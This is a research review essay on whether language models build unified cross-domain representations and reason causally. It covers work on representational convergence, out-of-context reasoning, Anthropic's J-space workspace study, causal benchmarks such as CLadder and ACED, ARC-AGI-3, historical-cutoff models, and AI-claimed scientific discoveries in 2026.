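The claim that better language models agree more with vision models has survived in a weaker form. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models depart from the original trend when reasoning benchmarks measure their ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with alignment at 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and at 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with alignment. With good captions, the neighbour score rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two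 models of the same kind. These results again use ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so they concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues also accept.

Koepke and colleagues say this coarse agreement is what one would expect from overlapping internet data. People photograph and write about the same things, far more often dogs and cars than bacteria or dark matter, and they use the same categories in both. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the distinctions shared by vision and language models match human judgments. Overlapping data would predict this match, but so would Huh and colleagues' view that the networks are recovering the world, since people live in that same world. Separating the two explanations would require networks trained on records that people did not select or label, and the comparisons so far mostly use photographs and captions.

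### One picture, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces, each used in its own context, and to tangle those pieces with unrelated ones. They call the result a fractured entangled representation, which is nearly the opposite of convergence on a good representation. A network might do arithmetic with one set of parts in calculus and another in physics, so learning a better method for calculus would not improve its physics. Ideally, a network would have one part for each ability and reuse it wherever it applies.

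Kumar and colleagues tested this on very small networks. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Each hidden unit also produces a picture, so a researcher can see how the network builds up the final image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked while a program randomly varied the networks. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. They then used gradient descent to train other networks to produce exactly the same image.

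Two networks can draw the same symmetrical face using different internal representations. One can use a unit that computes exp(−x²), where x is the horizontal position measured from the centre line. This unit gives the same value at equal distances on either side, so the network can draw both eyes from its output, and changing one weight will then widen both. The other network can draw each eye with separate units, so changing one weight distorts only one eye.

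The real networks differed internally in much this way. The evolved ones came close to having one reusable part for each feature, and changing their weights varied the underlying concepts much better than changing the weights of the trained ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed but differ under interventions. The two face networks produce identical images, but widening the left eye affects the right eye differently in each.

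It is doubtful how far this extends. Each network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it was never tested on a new case where a shared representation of an eye would have helped. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the Picbreeder networks had no fixed target and their connections evolved along with their weights. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always fractures concepts, and they present the hypothesis only as a possibility for large models.

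Evidence from other networks is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that each support answers in a narrow range, which looks a good deal like fractured arithmetic. But the transformer that learned addition modulo 113 by gradient descent uses the same five circles for every pair of numbers.

### A hidden fact in scattered documents

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can use a fact learned from one kind of document in another, which they could not do if their knowledge were in separate compartments. The test was demanding because no single document contained the fact. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements of the distance between a city with a made-up name and various real cities. They then asked the models about the made-up city, with no distances in the prompt and no room to write out reasoning. The models could identify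 the city as Paris and answer further questions that depended on knowing this.

The distances determine the answer only when combined. Suppose the unknown city is 340 km from London and 880 km from Berlin. Paris and a patch of the North Sea both fit, and a third distance, 1,100 km from Rome, leaves only Paris. During fine-tuning, each statement changed the weights a little, and by the end the made-up name was connected with what the model had already learned about Paris.

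In other experiments of the same form, models trained only on the results of single coin tosses could state whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write out the function that linked them and compute its inverse, a task not in the fine-tuning data. Treutlein and colleagues also report that the ability is unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure is complex.

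These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model stores each domain's knowledge separately, because the training and test questions had different forms and shared only the hidden fact. They are weaker evidence that a model can build a connection between domains, because the model had already learned from ordinary text where Paris is and what people eat there. Fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to that knowledge.

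### A workspace inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for where such connections might occur. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they report that Claude, the company's language model, has a small set of internal representations that many different processes can use. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most brain activity goes on in separate specialised processes, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a common space from which all of them can read. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

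They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. If someone adds a tiny vector v to the activations h at some layer, the final activations change by roughly Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each final activation is to each earlier one. J differs from one text to another, so the researchers average it over a thousand texts, and over all later positions in each:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

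Multiplying J by the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at that layer. Moving the activations in the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to talk about France from whatever makes the word likely in one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

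*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a representation of France that serves questions about the country's capital, currency and continent. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

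Researchers can test whether a model uses one representation across domains by swapping the activations along two words' directions and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model has a single representation of France, swapping it with Japan's should change its answers about the country's capital, currency and continent from Paris, the euro and Europe to Tokyo, the yen and Asia. If the model has separate representations of France for geography and money, some of those answers would stay the same.

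The lens selects directions only for their effect on the model's output, so the same directions might not have mattered for reasoning that does not appear in the output. The finding that they do is the best evidence so far that a large model has a common format for different subjects. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and that most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. The work also comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the model, although its *External commentary*, a collection of invited responses from outside experts, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

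*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) applies the same tool across networks. The directions for words in language models and for objects in vision models mostly match after a single rotation. The researchers took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one picture region in a model that handles both pictures and text. This changed which object the second model identified in that region and nowhere else. The result is stronger evidence than matching neighbours because it shows that the second model can use what the first one learned. It gives less support to the idea that the two models learned these directions independently, since models that handle both pictures and text usually contain a language model and train on captioned pictures.

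Misra replied to the workspace finding in July 2026 with an essay that Columbia University lists as *Anthropic found a workspace inside Claude. We know what it is, and what it isn't*. The title suggests that he accepts the finding but disputes some of the conclusions people draw from it. That position is consistent with his general theory, since a model that reweights a fixed set of explanations could apply any of its concepts to any question and still lack the concept it needs. The workspace is evidence against separate compartments, but it has little bearing on whether a model can go beyond the explanations it acquired in training.

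### What a joining theory has to do

Newton's law of gravitation applies to both falling apples and the Moon, and it can be used to predict the Moon's acceleration from the apple's. An apple near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. A body on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates at 4π²r/T². For the Moon, with an orbital radius of 384,000 km and a period of 27.3 days, that is also 0.0027, so the law fits the Moon without adjustment.

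A network can share features between apples and the Moon without connecting the two domains as a theory does. It might place their representations close together because both are round, or because both appear in books about Newton, but neither fact implies an acceleration. The network connects the domains as a theory does only if what it learns about one changes its answers about the other by the amount that a law covering both requires.

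Matching neighbours show only that two networks group things alike, not that one representation serves many domains. Claude's representation of France is used to answer many questions, but the facts it connects are independent of each other, so nobody can work out a country's currency from its capital. The experiments of Treutlein and colleagues are a better test. What a model learned from distances correctly changed its answers about other matters, though it already had most of the connections. Their experiment with functions is a better test still, because computing an inverse from forward examples alone requires the rule itself, but both tasks concern the same function. For gravity, the evidence so far is negative. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues did not carry one force law over to a new task, and the three language models they tested did not identify the inverse-square law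 when the prompt did not name it.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on scattered reports of laboratory measurements that follow an invented law of gravity, in which the attraction between two weights falls with the cube of the distance. The reports would never mention the sea. The model would then be asked how much stronger the tides would be if the Moon were half as far away. Tides depend on the difference between the Moon's pull on the near and far sides of the Earth, which varies as 1/r³ under Newton's law and as 1/r⁴ under the invented one. A model that had stored the measurements as facts about laboratories would answer eight times, while one that had generalized them to gravity would answer sixteen.

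## Causal reasoning and scientific discovery by language models

Tests of large language models seldom involve a law that applies both in the laboratory and at sea. Early causal tests consisted of questions about everyday causes and effects. Later tests described a small system in a paragraph and required a formal inference about it. In the newest tests, the model experiments on a simulated system or plays a game that comes without instructions.

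### A causal question in a paragraph

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions spread over Pearl's three levels. As *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the method, a program computes each answer from a causal graph, and the question is then put into English. Here is a question in the same style, with invented numbers:

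"Exercise affects sleep and fitness. Sleep affects fitness. Of people who do not exercise, 35% are fit. Of people who exercise, 60% are fit. Does exercise increase the chance of being fit?"

The formal solution takes three steps:

1. The question is about an intervention, so the answer depends on whether P(fit | do(exercise)) is greater than P(fit | do(no exercise)).
2. Nothing in the description causes exercise, so exercise and fitness have no common cause, and both probabilities equal the observed ones.
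3. The difference is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, so the answer is yes.

If age affected both exercise and fitness, step 2 would fail, and the solver would need separate percentages for each age group.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 items about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. An item might list the correlations that the chain A → B → C shares with the fork A ← B → C. The claim that A causes B does not follow from these correlations, because it is false in the fork.

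Early models did poorly on CLadder, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 62.0%, according to the published figures that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reproduces. Jin and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to extract the graph, classify the question, collect the numbers and write a formula. The prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on association questions from 63.0% to 83.4%, but on counterfactual questions only from 60.6% to 62.1%.

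Fine-tuned models scored high on Corr2Cause, but rewording the questions lowered their scores sharply. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) cites an F1 score of 94.7% for RoBERTa, a small language model. (F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims accepted.) Paraphrasing the questions lowered RoBERTa's score to 55.5%, and renaming the variables lowered GPT-3's from 85.5% to 47.0%.

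### What 95% on CLadder means

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reran CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason before answering and 81.4% when it could not. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning and 84.4% without. The 2023 GPT-4 scored 71.0% on the same questions.

Familiar words do not explain these scores. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.1% on CLadder's questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal links contradict common sense. *CausalDS* (2026) gave two models the same numerical problems set in four different stories, and most of their answers stayed the same.

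Models that answer immediately seem to rely on the wording of a causal question. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ and left the rest of each CLadder question unchanged. The average accuracy of five small models on intervention questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger open-weight models lost 6.7 points on average. The loss was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, where the small models were probably biased toward an answer before they processed the numbers. Yu and Zhou report far larger losses on two benchmarks of everyday causal knowledge, but there they replaced every noun, which can make a question unanswerable even for a person, such as what broke when somebody dropped an X₁ on an X₂.

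Clarke and colleagues think the high scores have a different explanation: CLadder's program leaves patterns in its questions, and models learned these patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data. In the exercise question, comparing the two percentages gives the right answer without using the graph, and this works for nearly all questions of that type. Another type describes two causes of a common effect, such as talent and good looks among film stars, and asks whether one affects the other. The right answer is "yes" if the question contains an extra "not" and "no" otherwise.

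To test how much such patterns could explain, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were features such as the question's length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained certain phrases.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
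| Two causes of a common effect | 100% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6% | 88.9% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

(The language models reasoned before answering.) The benchmark is a weak test, because a score of 87% is possible without any causal inference. But the second and third rows fit badly with the claim that the language models learned the patterns from leaked copies. The rule about "not" is the easiest pattern in the benchmark, and two of the three models had evidently not learned it. On counterfactuals without chance, the forest did no better than guessing, while the models got about nine in ten right. In an invented example of that type, a lamp lights if either of two switches is on, both are on, and the question is whether the lamp would be lit if the first were off.

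Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal inference. This is weak evidence, because about a quarter of the questions ask only for an overall probability or a correlation, which don't require a graph, and many others can be answered by comparing two percentages.

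When all the probabilities were removed, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. This is partly because the 37 stories with real words in CLadder's easy set fix the direction of each effect, so a solver who knows the story can often guess. The most worrying result concerns GPT-5.2, apparently answering without reasoning. Deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" changed its answers to one question from always right to almost always wrong.

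Finally, Clarke and colleagues tested the models on *CounterBench* (2025), a similar set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored alike, which is odd because they are 38 points apart on a similar test. The skill may not transfer, but someone should check by hand whether CounterBench's official answers follow from its questions before treating the scores as a failure of reasoning.

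Current models can work through a fully stated causal problem, and they no longer need familiar words to do so. This weakens the causal-parrot objection, but scientists rarely receive the causal graph and the numbers together.

### Choosing the experiment

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses a very simple task of this kind. The agent chooses which objects to place on a detector that lights up according to a hidden rule. If the detector stays dark with A alone and with B alone, lights up with both, and goes dark again when the agent removes A, the agent has evidence that the detector needs both objects. When any single object was enough to light the detector, every agent in the study found the rule on every run.

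CausaLab is a harder test, set in an imaginary laboratory of crystals. Zhang reports that with six variables and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted a new crystal's frequency 92% of the time, but the causal graph it proposed had an F1 score of 0.47. When it could also intervene, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and the graph's F1 score was 0.80.

The reason is probably that the agent can see all of the new crystal's other properties. It can fit a formula for frequency to the old records and apply it without knowing whether temperature affects conductivity or the other way round. This is a small example of the sceptics' premise, since the task rewards prediction and the agent can succeed without knowing the mechanism.

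The agents also stopped too early, leaving roughly half their interventions unused, and the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agents' own data. Having the agent check its hypothesis against the data once raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. These failures seem to come more from not checking hypotheses than from an inability to represent causes.

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on simulated production systems whose output has dropped, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The model has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments, each of which returns data on 400 units. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so background knowledge does not help. To pass, the model must recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly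 correct account of the cause.

GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The type of hidden structure made a large difference to how often the recommended fix worked:

| Hidden structure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause responds to only one setting | 83% | 61% | 65% |
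| The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The second row matters most for the dispute about correlation. In those systems, following the correlations in the observed data means turning a control in the direction that makes things worse. Astra found a working fix in more than half of them, which an agent relying only on correlations could not have done. The sample is small, with six systems of each type and three runs per system for the two OpenAI models.

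The last two rows seem to reflect a limit on search. Chen and colleagues traced every experiment and found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. Agents that did try a working fix almost always recommended it. The agents interpreted the evidence well enough once they had it, but they had difficulty deciding what to try next.

Answering a causal question and investigating a system also turned out to be different skills. In a second set of tasks, Chen and colleagues told the agents which causal question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79% to 90% of the main questions correctly, depending on the agent's setup, although it almost never repaired a production system. Astra, the best at repairs, answered 41% to 77% correctly.

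### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. When the games were released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

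Those scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that relays game states and moves between the game and the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Since the model was the same, the 37-point gap probably came more from difficulty keeping track of what it had seen than from difficulty working out the rules.

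A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months makes a fixed inability to learn unfamiliar rules unlikely. It is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that small agents learned a general method of experimenting and applied it to new systems. But the rise does not establish how the models improved, because developers knew the format from March onwards and could have trained them on thousands of similar games.

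Causes are also relatively easy to learn in a game. The player's own moves are interventions, so hidden factors rarely influence both the choice of move and the outcome. Such confounding makes the broken production systems difficult. A player doesn't need a compact theory to win, because a list of what each move did in each situation could be enough to make considerable progress.

### A physicist who stops reading in 1911

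A modern model can't be used to test whether a language model could make a discovery as large as general relativity, because its training data already contains the answer. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, but a model may still recognise an answer from its training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a cleaner test, which is to see whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (reported in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

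As with Misra's 1915 cutoff, the training text could already include special relativity and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The model would have to work out curved spacetime from those ideas. Language also matters, since Einstein published in German and the collections of old text researchers have used are almost entirely English.

The attempt closest to this test is GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model by Michael Hla. He trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts, then on example questions and answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla explains that the prompts present evidence of the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay, and the model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain it. These are mostly the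 puzzles that led to quantum theory, so the model faced a different problem from the one Hassabis proposed.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he names a later version, v11, as the best. The score is hard to interpret because the model card does not define the scale. Hla also chose the training step with the highest evaluation score, which tends to inflate the result. *GPT-1905*, by mhla, describes a related model trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. That model would suit a test of special relativity better, because its training data includes Lorentz's theory of the electron but not Einstein's response to it.

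In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-1900 independently, alongside their own TypewriterLM and Levine and colleagues' talkie. The science questions in the table come from ARC-Challenge, a school-level set unrelated to the ARC Prize games. The last column gives the share of historical events before the cutoff that the model could date and describe.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Science questions | Events recalled |
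|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

A model that guessed would score about 25% on the science questions. Some questions need later knowledge, and all are in modern English, which puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. Even allowing for this, GPT-1900 is plainly a weak model. Its failure to invent quantum theory would no more show a limit on language models than a ten-year-old's failure would show a limit on people. Poor transcriptions add to the problem. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

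Another reason success would be hard to interpret is that text from after the cutoff date can leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues found that their model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the catalogue dated some journals by their first issue and so let in later volumes. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard 22-billion-token base model was trained on some text from after 1900, which is why he built a second, cleaner one. The version that scored 0.58 appears to derive from the standard model.

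Tests for leaks of post-cutoff text into the training data are less informative for weaker models. GPT-1900 could date and describe none of the events after its cutoff, but it could do so for only one in eighteen of the events before it. The training data could therefore include a later editor's preface explaining light quanta without such a test revealing it.

Training after the first stage can also introduce later knowledge. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Rewards have a similar effect if the grader knows modern physics. If one answer in a thousand happens to suggest that light comes in packets, a grader who rewards it can make it the model's usual answer.

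Leading prompts also help the model. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results to choose from and no assurance that the established theory was at fault. In the prompts, Hla picks out the important results and tells the model that they are a problem. A similar prompt for general relativity would give away more of the answer because, as Zahavy stresses, hardly any observations contradicted Newton's theory.

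A correct number would be more convincing evidence of discovery by a model than a suggestive sentence. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, gives about twice that, 1.75 arcseconds. A model with a 1911 training cutoff would have to derive the 1.75 figure, whereas it could copy 0.83 from a journal.

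Talkie's cutoff is the end of 1930, after both theories of relativity, so it can only be used to test whether a model can arrive at later ideas. Levine and colleagues suggest Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography as tests. So far they have given models of this kind short problems in Python, which was created decades later, with some worked examples and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a few. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverses, although a one-character change could also happen by chance in 100 attempts.

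### Discoveries claimed in 2026

Current models have begun to produce new results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reports that they include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

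A proof that passes Lean is about as certain as anything in mathematics, provided that the formal statement means the same thing as the English one. The other proofs need human referees, and reviewing 722 manuscripts will take some time. The Lean-checked proofs are already strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat or blend what they have read.

Both of the results named above concern connections between fields that people had already proposed. In 1859 Riemann used the zeta function to connect prime numbers with the calculus of complex numbers, and in 1950 Hodge proposed a connection between the shape of a space and the equations that define it. A model that proves something about an existing connection does less than critics mean when they ask for a theory that joins two domains.

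Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell how much the model contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they match the pattern in the production systems, where agents ran experiments competently but struggled to choose them.

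Skill at proof may help with inventing premises. Finding a proof is more creative than Zahavy's word "deduction" suggests, because proving a hard theorem often requires a new definition or an unexpected intermediate claim. Working out consequences quickly would also help a human or AI physicist try many candidate theories and discard most of them.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which candidate is correct. The proof assistant Lean will accept theorems about both flat and curved space, because both are consistent. Riemann described curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, but a machine that could prove every theorem about them would still have had to propose the physical hypothesis that a falling apple follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime.
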